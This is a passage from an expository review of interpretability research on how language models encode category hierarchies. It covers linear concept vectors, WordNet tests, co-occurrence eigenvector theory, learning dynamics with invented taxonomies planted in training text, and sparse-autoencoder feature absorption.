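The step from animal to bird separates birds from other animals. Adding the animal vector should not affect that contrast, so the step must be at right angles to the animal vector. If the animal vector is (2, 0, 0), the bird vector (2, 1, 0) and the fish vector (2, 0, 1), then the steps from animal to bird and to fish are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both at right angles to the animal vector. The bird and fish vectors still have a cosine of 0.8, because both contain the animal vector. A robin vector would add another step at right angles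 to the previous one. Concepts that share more of their ancestors therefore have more similar vectors.

### Whitening and dominant directions

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the coordinates. The vectors of a language model usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and these dominant directions can determine most of the distances and angles. Park and colleagues remove this imbalance by whitening:

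*g*(*w*) = *C*^(−1/2) [*u*(*w*) − *m*],

where *u*(*w*) is the original unembedding vector, *m* is the average over the vocabulary and *C* is the covariance matrix. After whitening, the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, so a coordinate for word frequency can no longer swamp one for animacy.

Whitening doesn't change the model's predictions as long as the final activation undergoes the opposite transformation. Every word's score then changes by the same constant, *h* · *m*, which cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The model's output is therefore compatible with many sets of distances between words. Park and colleagues chose whitening because it places concepts that can vary independently roughly at right angles, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. The result of an RSA comparison between these vectors and a brain region would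 depend on the choice to whiten.

### Tests on the WordNet tree

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They used WordNet categories, each of which contains every word below it in the hierarchy, so "mammal" includes "dog". They took every category with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For each category, they looked for a direction in which its words had similar, high values, and used it as the concept vector.

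The researchers fitted each concept vector *v* on 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. Dividing *v* · *g*(*w*) by the squared length of *v* should give 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. On average, held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for held-out words fell to about 0. The words of a WordNet category therefore share a component in the model's vectors. Tests on Meta's open model LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results.

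Related categories also had similar vectors, and the cosines between concept vectors broadly followed the distances in WordNet. After shuffling, a parent and child still had similar vectors, because the parent's words include the child's, but siblings such as bird and mammal, which share the parent "animal", no longer did. Shared words can't explain the original similarity between siblings, so it is some of the best evidence for a tree in these vectors.

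Park and colleagues then calculated what happens when someone adds the vector for a wide contrast to the model's activation. The numbers are changes in log odds, averaged over pairs of words, with standard deviations:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Finer contrast | Change in finer contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
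| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The finer contrasts hardly change on average, but for a single pair of words, a standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about three. The test is also less independent than it looks. The change equals the product of the added vector with the difference between the two word vectors, so it doesn't depend on the input text. Park and colleagues also estimated the concept vectors for this test from all the words in each category, with none held out. The table therefore describes the geometry of the unembedding vectors more than the model's behaviour.

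### Right angles for made-up categories

To test the main prediction, Park and colleagues calculated the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0 for true parents and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random category. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. If a child and a random "parent" have vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between the parent and the step is −1/√2, or about −0.71. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the contrast then largely reflects the trivial fact that a vector has a length greater than zero.

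The result for true parents can also arise without any meaningful categories. Take "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond", and suppose that their vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Let the parent category contain all four words and the child only "dog" and "sandwich". If each concept vector is the average of its words, then

*v*(parent) · *v*(parent) = 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4,

*v*(child) · *v*(parent) = 2 × (1/2) × (1/4) = 1/4.

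The difference is zero, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. This happens only because the parent contains the child's words.

Park and colleagues recognised this problem, since shuffled vectors also gave right angles when they used all the words. They then estimated each concept vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all the child's words. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but became clearly negative for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues note that even a cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in so many dimensions.

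However, a simple calculation also produces values of this size. If the word vectors are at right angles to each other, the expected products give a cosine of about −0.24 when the child contains half of its parent's words, and about −0.16 when it contains a quarter. The parent's average includes words that the child's sample lacks, which makes the parent vector too long for the right angle to hold. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words share a component, so different samples have similar averages. The control therefore shows that the categories are coherent, but it is weaker evidence for a geometry specific to hierarchies.

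*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, applied Park and colleagues' method to categories made of unrelated objects, and to animal categories with random numbers in place of the trained unembedding vectors. Neither should have passed, but both gave much the same results as the original categories. Words for joy also scattered around zero along the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. The critique concludes that whitening and the large number of dimensions make the right angles trivial. This is a strong objection to the test for right angles, but it doesn't explain the results for held-out words or the similarity between siblings, both of which disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors.

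The right angles also don't appear everywhere. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park's estimator to activations of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, as they processed texts about mathematical concepts. The theory requires a cosine of 0, but the cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents, nearly the same as the −0.70 for random ones. These vectors came from whole texts rather than single words, so the result limits how far the theory extends but doesn't contradict the WordNet tests.

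### Co-occurrence falls with distance in the tree

Nava and Wyart began with the text itself. They counted how often nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and ignoring words outside their list of nouns. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities, their measure of co-occurrence is

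*M*(*i*, *j*) = 2 [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)] / [*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)].

It is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they do so three times as often. It can't exceed 2.

They then compared this measure with the number of links between two words in a simplified version of the WordNet tree. On average it fell roughly exponentially with the distance *d*:

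*f*(*d*) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235*d*).

A word and its parent, which are one link apart, have an average co-occurrence value of 0.57, which corresponds to appearing together about 80% more often than chance. The average falls to 0.166, or 18% more often than chance, for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", which are two links apart. It falls to 0.014, or 1.4% more often than chance, for words four links apart, such as "bird" and "flower", which are connected through "animal", "organism" and "plant". Individual pairs vary around these averages. Co-occurrence also fell with distance among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the depth of that ancestor doesn't explain the trend.

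Word2vec, an older method, learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Earlier work had shown that these vectors can be approximated from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector assigns a value to each word so that multiplying by *M* only rescales the values, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Multiplying a word's value by the square root of the eigenvalue gives one coordinate of that word's vector. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore correspond to the directions in which the word vectors vary most.

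### Four words worked through

Take just four words from the bottom of Nava and Wyart's example tree. Their fitted formula gives this matrix:

| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Its eigenvectors follow the tree:

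| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing, as all four words share it | 1.967 + 0.166 + 2 × 0.014 ≈ 2.16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 ≈ 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flower from tree | 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Bird from fish | 1.967 − 0.166 ≈ 1.80 |

After the common pattern, the widest division has the largest eigenvalue, exceeding those of the finer splits by 2[*f*(2) − *f*(4)], or about 0.30. If siblings appeared together no more often than cousins, this difference would be zero and the matrix would contain no tree. The ordering needs no added rule about categories, because it follows from words in the same branch appearing together slightly more often than words in different branches.

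The last two patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. One such mixture is (1, −1, 1, −1), which groups flowers with birds and trees with fish. A researcher who looked only at this eigenvector could mistake it for a new category.

The gap grows when the tree also includes the words "organism", "plant" and "animal". With the same formula, the common pattern has an eigenvalue of about 3.47, the division between plants and animals 2.71, and the two finer splits 1.80 each. The division between plants and animals is stronger because "plant" appears relatively often with both "flower" and "tree", and "animal" with both "bird" and "fish".

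### Why the order holds in larger trees

Nava and Wyart proved that this pattern is general. Their first theorem covers any tree in which every branching point has two equal branches, as long as *M* depends only on distance in the tree. Let *φ*(*ℓ*) be a pattern that has the same value for all words at level *ℓ* and is zero elsewhere. Let *ψ*(*u*, *r*) be a pattern over the words *r* levels below a branching point *u*, positive in one branch and equally negative in the other. Every eigenvector can then take one of two forms:

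Σ *c*(*ℓ*) *φ*(*ℓ*), or Σ *a*(*r*) *ψ*(*u*, *r*) for a single branching point *u*,

where *c*(*ℓ*) and *a*(*r*) are weights. An eigenvector of the first form differs only between levels, for example between "organism" and "bird". One of the second form describes a single split and leaves all other parts of the tree at zero.

The proof uses the symmetry of the tree. In the split between birds and fish, for example, every word in the bird branch has a counterpart in the fish branch with the opposite sign and at the same distance from the word "flower". Their contributions to "flower" cancel, so multiplying by *M* never carries the split into another part of the tree.

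The second theorem gives the order. Let *λ*(*h*) be the largest eigenvalue for a split with *h* levels of words below it, and let *L* be the number of levels below the top of the whole tree. Then

*λ*(*L*) ≥ *λ*(*L* − 1) ≥ … ≥ *λ*(1).

The matrix for a taller subtree's split is symmetric and contains the matrix for a shorter one in its upper-left corner, so its largest eigenvalue is at least as large. If co-occurrence is also positive and falls with distance, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue overall has the same sign for every word. The main eigenvector of each split then gives all the words in one branch the same sign and all the words in the other the opposite sign.

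The theorems extend to trees with three or more equal branches at each point. WordNet is much less regular, with branches of different sizes and depths, and real co-occurrence is noisy. Small departures from these assumptions should mix only patterns with similar eigenvalues, but how well the theory describes real vectors has to be tested.

### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 15-word trees taken from WordNet. Only 21 words had enough suitable descendants to serve as the top of a tree, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each. For each tree, they compared the first *k* eigenvectors predicted by the theory with the first *k* computed from the real word vectors. Their score is 1 when the two sets span the same space and averages *k*/15 by chance. Comparing whole sets avoids the problem that eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can be mixed together.

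Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts, and these matched the predicted order well above chance. This test is partly circular, because the formula's predictions come from the same counts. The test on Gemma 2B is more independent, because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting the next token in three trillion tokens of text. Its unembedding vectors also aligned with the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels. In a stricter control, Nava and Wyart kept the 15 vectors of each tree and shuffled only their positions. The real arrangement still scored higher, so the match depends on where each word belongs in the tree.

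With trees of only seven words, 144 words could serve as the top word, and the order of the splits held for most of them. The order also held without whitening, as long as the researchers subtracted the average vector, whereas Park's right angles disappeared. The order of the splits is therefore a more robust finding than the right angles.

Nava and Wyart also applied Park's test to artificial vectors calculated only from the formula *f*(*d*). The step from parent to child was again nearly at right angles to the parent, although the cosines varied more than in Gemma. Co-occurrence that falls with distance is therefore enough to produce the pattern. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since unrelated words can also produce right angles in some versions of it. The same formula also predicts the order of the splits, which is a better argument against a special mechanism.

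The theory describes word2vec, not the training of a language model, so it doesn't prove that Gemma acquired its tree in this way. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account that is closer to language models, starting from which words can follow which contexts. In its example, one of the main patterns separates plant properties, such as using sunlight for food, from animal properties, such as hunting in groups. Stronger patterns are learned faster, which is relevant to how a tree forms during training.

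A tree that comes from word statistics can still reflect real categories. "Bird" and "fish" appear together partly because people know that both are animals and write about them accordingly. Under the co-occurrence account, however, the model does not need a part that specifically represents category membership.

### From child to parent inside the model

Nava and Wyart tested their theory on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, giving the models isolated words such as "Cat". The activations matched the theory much less closely than unembedding vectors did, but more closely than shuffled vectors did.

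Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for categories inside the model in another way. They gave models prompts that ask for a thing's parent, such as "Tokyo is part of", and studied how the activation for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer leads to the one for "Japan" in a later layer. They approximated this computation with a linear map:

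parent activation ≈ *W* · (child activation) + *b*,

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector. Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of its children. To identify a child's parent, the researchers chose the direction with the largest dot product with the child's activation.

The study covered organisms, places, people, organisations and research topics, and included multi-token names, which Park's method can't handle. The researchers fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For example, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only items whose parents the model could identify in a multiple-choice question, so the results don't show how models represent relations they get wrong.

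They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. For this they subtracted the direction of the true parent from a child's activations, added that of another parent, and checked whether the model now gave the new parent a higher probability. The results for organisms were:

| Model | Correct parent identified | Output successfully changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
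| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

Across all five subjects, the fitted directions changed the output of Llama 3.1 8B in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. With shuffled parent labels, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps therefore recover specific parents, and their directions influence the model's predictions. In Qwen3 14B, a simple readout can still find an organism's parent, but changing the same directions rarely changes the answer. As in studies that apply linear classifiers to visual cortex, a successful readout doesn't show that the system uses the information in that form.

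The readout can classify a word correctly at one level of a tree and incorrectly at the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but then labeled it "fish" rather than "mammal" at the next level.

The maps were also partly specific to a subject area. A map fitted on one area could often identify parents in another, but its directions were much less effective at changing the model's output in that other area. This is evidence against a single mechanism for category membership that works the same way for animals, places and professions. It is less clear whether the organism tree has its own mechanism, because a linear map can describe a relation without showing how the model learned or computes it.

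Changing a child's direct parent sometimes changed its wider categories as well. In one example, Sakata and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B to move the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although the researchers had edited only the country. In comparable edits of places, the model switched to the new country in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. Because the wider categories changed more often than the country, these figures don't show that an edit passes up the tree one step at a time, and Sakata and colleagues don't claim that it does.

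### Ambiguous words and context

Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words. They chose one suitable word for each WordNet meaning, which left 11,735 of the 17,566 nouns that were single tokens in Gemma. A word such as "bat" belongs in two places in the tree but has only one unembedding vector. The theory doesn't yet cover how a model's activations separate the two senses.

Context also changes the vectors of words with a single meaning. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave 23 language models the same words in prompts about each word's category, its appearance or a typical situation. Each word's vector moved in its own direction, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these movements. The vectors of words for concrete things moved in more uniform directions than those of abstract words. The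 movements were also similar across models, so the pattern in one model helped predict how the vectors of new words would move in another.

Hu and colleagues found that the models' word similarities agreed better with one another than with those of word2vec and a similar method, and that the gap grew in later layers. Scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement. They conclude that the models share more than co-occurrence statistics. The comparison does show that fixed word vectors lack something the models share. But text contains much richer statistics than counts of nearby words, including word order and whole sentences, and the models may agree because they learned from similar text. Hu and colleagues didn't test the WordNet tree, so their results don't show whether context sharpens the categories or only shifts the words within them.

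Most of these models are small by current standards. The WordNet tests on unembedding vectors used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in Sakata's study had 14 billion. The category directions had less influence on the output for organisms in that model than in the study's other models, so the findings from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones.

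## A made-up taxonomy planted in training text

Clustering the vectors of real words can show that a trained model has a category tree, but not how the model acquired it. The training text contains a huge number of sentences about robins, including some that state outright that a robin is a bird. Some researchers therefore invent categories, plant them in a model's training text and track what the model learns. A mathematical theory of much simpler networks predicts what they should find.

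### Why broad divisions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns which properties belong to which items. If the vector *x* identifies an item, the network's predictions are

*ŷ* = *W*₂ *W*₁ *x*,

where the matrix *W*₁ holds the weights from the input to a hidden layer, and *W*₂ those from the hidden layer to the properties. Training adjusts both matrices in small steps to reduce the squared error.

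Their example has two animals and two plants. This is a slightly larger version, in which every item has three properties:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value *s* measures how strong the link is. The patterns over the items are the same as those that Nava and Wyart derived from word co-occurrence:

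| Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | What it separates | Strength *s* | Half learned, with hidden layer | Half learned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals from plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Canary from salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Oak from rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The last two columns follow from the theory. When the weights start out small and random, the network learns each mode independently of the others. Let *a* be the strength that a mode has reached in the network so far. It grows at the rate

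d*a*/d*t* = (2/*τ*) *a* (*s* − *a*),

where *τ* sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first because the two layers have to build up together, and a change in one has little effect while the other is near zero. The mode then rises steeply and levels off at *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns strong modes first. The table gives times in units of *τ* for modes that start at 0.001. Without a hidden layer, the network learns all the modes at the same pace, so the order comes from the depth of the network as well as from the data.

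Saxe and colleagues also showed that broader divisions have larger singular values when items inherit their properties down a tree, with occasional random changes along the branches. Other data can produce a different order. For example, the network can learn a middle level first if the groups at that level differ strongly from one another.

Learning the modes in sequence causes temporary errors. Before the network separates the canary from the salmon, for example, it treats both simply as animals, and its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.4 before returning to zero.

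It also affects how the network extends new knowledge. Suppose someone teaches the network a new property of the canary by changing only the weights that lead to that property. If *h*(*i*) is the hidden-layer vector of item *i*, the network predicts the property for another item *j* with strength

*h*(*j*) · *h*(canary) / *h*(canary) · *h*(canary).

Once the network has learned the animal–plant division but nothing finer, this value is 1 for the salmon and 0.21 for the oak. By the end of training, the values are 0.37 and 0.14. The network still extends the property more to the other animal than to the plant, but less to both than before.

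In the theory, two networks that learn the same table from small random weights also end up with nearly identical distances between items, even though their individual units respond differently. Saxe and colleagues speculate that this could explain why distances between items are similar in human and monkey IT. The argument requires both systems to learn from the same environment, which is a much bigger assumption for visual cortex and a text-only model than for human and monkey IT.

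### Eight entities with invented names

Language models are highly nonlinear, and they learn from sentences rather than tables of properties. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models still acquire a tree from shared properties. They used models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text and versions saved during training.

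The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a balanced tree, with two groups of four, each divided into two pairs. Every entity had six shared properties, two from each level of the tree. Entities in the same pair shared all six, those in the same group but different pairs shared four, and those in different groups shared two. The names and properties were pronounceable nonsense, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", so they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

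The researchers turned these facts into text using thirty sentence templates, with openings such as "Observations show that". No sentence named a category. They then took partly trained models and continued training them on the original text for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 text sequences in each batch contained invented facts, which made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens.

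Facts from the whole tree appeared in random order, so the names of related entities were no closer together in the text than other names. The models could therefore learn the categories only from the properties that entities shared.

### Measuring property induction

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones are more likely to expect them in sparrows than in whales. Psychologists call this category-based property induction. Experiments on it use properties people know nothing about, so their answers depend on how they relate the animals.

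Sobotka and colleagues built a similar test into the training text. One entity had an extra property, the probe, which the text never mentioned for the other member of its pair, the target. The six remaining entities each had an extra property of their own, and these served as controls. If the model has learned the tree, it should consider the probe more likely than the controls for the target. The induction advantage is

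mean over templates of [log *p*(probe | target) − mean over controls of log *p*(control | target)].

A value of 0.69 means that the probe is about twice as likely as a typical control. All the candidate endings had the same number of tokens, so none had an advantage from being short. Ten of the 12 test templates were new to the models, so the models were unlikely to be completing a memorised sentence.

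In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe became more likely for the target than the controls did, but it remained less likely than properties the text had stated directly. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the probe lost its advantage over the controls. This is the most informative control in the study, because the text still mentioned the same entities and the same probe but gave no information about which entities belonged together.

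### Recovering the tree from activations

The activations changed in a similar way. In a middle-to-late layer, the vectors of two entities were more similar the more levels of the tree they shared. Clustering these vectors recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. Trees drawn from the same models before training on the invented facts did not match the invented tree.

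The clustering method makes this result look slightly stronger than it is. It joins all the groups into pairs in every round, so it always produces a balanced tree of the shape the researchers had chosen, and it only had to find which entities belonged where. A perfect match by luck is still unlikely, because eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways. The published trees also come from a single run. The rise in similarity with each shared level is an average over three runs with different invented words, and it doesn't depend on the clustering method.

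This is stronger evidence about the origin of a category tree than the clustering of real words. The researchers knew every fact the models had read about the entities, compared the same models before and after training, and could remove the shared properties. The similarities also appeared alongside a change in the models' predictions. However, Sobotka and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the tree-like arrangement causes the induction.

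Members of a pair also had identical shared properties, so a model that extends facts between items based on how much their properties overlap would pass the same test without representing the categories themselves. Psychologists have proposed a similar account of human induction.

### Exposure, model size and the prompt

After the researchers stopped adding facts about the invented tree to the training text at step 5,000, both the memorised facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead regrouped the same entities into a new tree, the models lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old grouping.

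Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented facts generalised more strongly, but larger models generalised less. With the same invented text, the induction advantage declined from the smallest Pythia model to the one with 2.8 billion parameters, and from OLMo 2 1B to OLMo 2 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately and so has less need to use what the facts have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. But each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not be the only difference between them. A larger model might also form the categories if trained on more text, and in practice developers do train larger models on more data.

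A prompt can also override the learned tree. The researchers trained two models with about a billion parameters to favour one grouping, then prompted them with examples that supported another. With enough examples, both models followed the grouping in the prompt.

The experiment left out much of what makes real categories difficult. It had only eight entities in a perfectly regular tree, and the facts appeared in every batch, far more regularly than rare facts do in real text. In a check with Pythia 160M, much larger batches reduced the invented facts to about 0.1% of the tokens. The order of the results stayed the same, but the model learned more slowly.

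Real categories also have exceptions. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) planted two invented categories in simple stories, including "pezzdens", which are fast, and trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch. When the text only repeated the plain fact, the model maintained the association in irrelevant contexts in 90% of comparisons, but a context that should have strengthened it, comparable to giving an aeroplane a strong engine, did so in only 3%. Text that contained only exceptions largely erased the association. A mixture of plain facts, examples, exceptions and informative contexts gave the best overall result, though the model passed only 51% of the comparisons. These categories had no levels, so nobody has yet shown how exceptions would affect a planted taxonomy.

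### Evidence on the order of learning

Sobotka and colleagues confirmed the theory's prediction about similarity but did not test whether the models learned the top of the tree first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a reason to expect this order, because their simplified model of next-token prediction follows the equations of Saxe and colleagues.

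Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, directly observed models learning broad categories before narrower ones in an artificial language. The language's words belonged to four broad categories that always appeared in the same sequence, and narrower categories determined which words could occur together. In one model, the vectors for words in the last two broad categories had separated by training step 24,000. The middle level appeared by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 other models followed the same order.

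Early in training, a model ranked all 40 words of the correct broad category above every other word, but mixed up the subcategories within it. It sometimes ranked a word that had never appeared in that position above one that had. This is the same kind of error as predicting that a salmon can fly. But the models had only one layer and four numbers per word, which may itself favour broad distinctions.

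Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as it learned which nouns follow verbs. For example, people give things to a family or to the public, but they go to the airport. The model's predictions for these two classes of verbs separated 50 training steps before its predictions for individual verbs within a class did. For two other classes, both changes began at the same time. Simple counts of which words follow each verb did not produce this pattern, so the early classes do not simply reflect those counts. The study covers two levels of verb categories, and its results may not extend to a deep tree of objects.

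Embeddings of object words may also settle early in training. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared word embeddings with people's similarity ratings throughout the training of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. The match approached its final level within about the first 15% of training, but they did not compare broad categories with narrow ones.

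Two studies seem to show the opposite order. *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are each active for few inputs. Midway through training, many features in a model trained on English and Japanese responded to a single token. Later, more responded to words with the same or related meanings, sometimes in both languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also reports that features specific to a token or language gradually become more general.

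These findings don't necessarily conflict with the theory. A feature for one token can appear before a feature for a concept even if the distances between words already reflect broad categories. Inaba and colleagues also classified only 100 features by hand at each of six points in training and did not arrange the concepts in a tree.

A category structure that forms early may also fade. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained models on small artificial languages in which every context had one correct continuation. In the simplest language, a context described a colour and a shape, and the continuation was a label such as "red circle". Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors. After thousands of passes through the same data, the vectors for contexts with different labels moved towards being equally far apart,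 especially in larger models. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the structure would also fade in that case.

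## Whether single features carry the category tree

A set of distances can form a category tree even if no single neuron represents any of the categories. In monkey IT, the population as a whole separates animate from inanimate things, but only six of Kiani's 674 neurons were selective for animate things in general. Researchers have used a second network to extract language-model features that respond to one nameable thing, such as female names or words beginning with S. If one feature responded to all animals and others to dogs or horses, identifiable parts of the model would represent the tree. But the second network's size and training affect which levels of the tree get their own feature.

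### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Many neurons in artificial networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Neuroscientists call a similar property of brain cells mixed selectivity. The usual explanation for artificial networks is the superposition hypothesis, which Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) describe in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if it spreads each feature over several neurons and few features are present at once.

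A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector *x* from a few active features. The activity of feature *i* is

*f*(*i*) = max(0, *e*(*i*) · *x* + *c*(*i*)),

where the vector *e*(*i*) and the number *c*(*i*) determine when the feature is active. Each feature also has an output vector *d*(*i*), and the reconstruction is

*x̂* = *f*(1) *d*(1) + *f*(2) *d*(2) + … + *b*₀,

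where *b*₀ is a constant vector. The output vectors together make up the dictionary, which usually has many more features than *x* has coordinates. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* [*f*(1) + *f*(2) + …].

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and *λ* sets its strength. The output vectors typically have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activities smaller. Some versions have no penalty and instead limit how many features can be active at once.

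Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding, now also applied to language models, could explain which patterns simple cells in visual cortex respond to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts this history and reports that automated scores for how well a feature can be described are similar for trained and random models. A good description of a feature therefore doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

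### Why an "animal" feature can miss dogs

A larger dictionary has room for narrower features, which may replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. It also cites earlier work in which only a third of the features in a dictionary twice the size represented something new.

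In feature absorption, the general feature survives but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that the sparsity penalty causes these gaps whenever one feature always accompanies another, as "animal" accompanies "dog". Let *a* be the direction for "animal" and *b* the extra step for "dog", both of length 1 and at right angles, as in Park's theory. The activation for a dog is then *a* + *b*. Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

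| | Separate features | Absorbed features |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of "animal" | *a* | *a* |
| Output vector of "dog" | *b* | (*a* + *b*)/√2 |
| Activity of "animal" for a dog | 1 | 0 |
| Activity of "dog" for a dog | 1 | 1.41 |
| Penalty for a dog | 2*λ* | 1.41*λ* |

The absorbed version has a lower training loss for every dog and the same loss for other animals, so training favours it. It is also easy to implement. If the "animal" feature uses *e* = *a* − *b*, its activity is 1 for an animal with activation *a* and 0 for a dog. If every kind of animal gets its own feature, the general "animal" feature is never active, and absorption has become splitting.

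The absorbed dictionary still contains the tree. If "cat" has absorbed "animal" in the same way, the output vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain *a*. With separate features, the two vectors are at right angles, and the "animal" feature connects dogs and cats because it is active for both. The same activations can therefore produce a tree of features or a tree of distances between features, depending on the dictionary.

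### Absorption in trained models

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct letter is known for every word. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for most words starting with S but not for "short". A second feature responded to "short", and its output vector pointed slightly in the direction for S. Switching off the second feature lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the S direction from the feature's output vector, so this feature was carrying the letter information in place of the general S feature.

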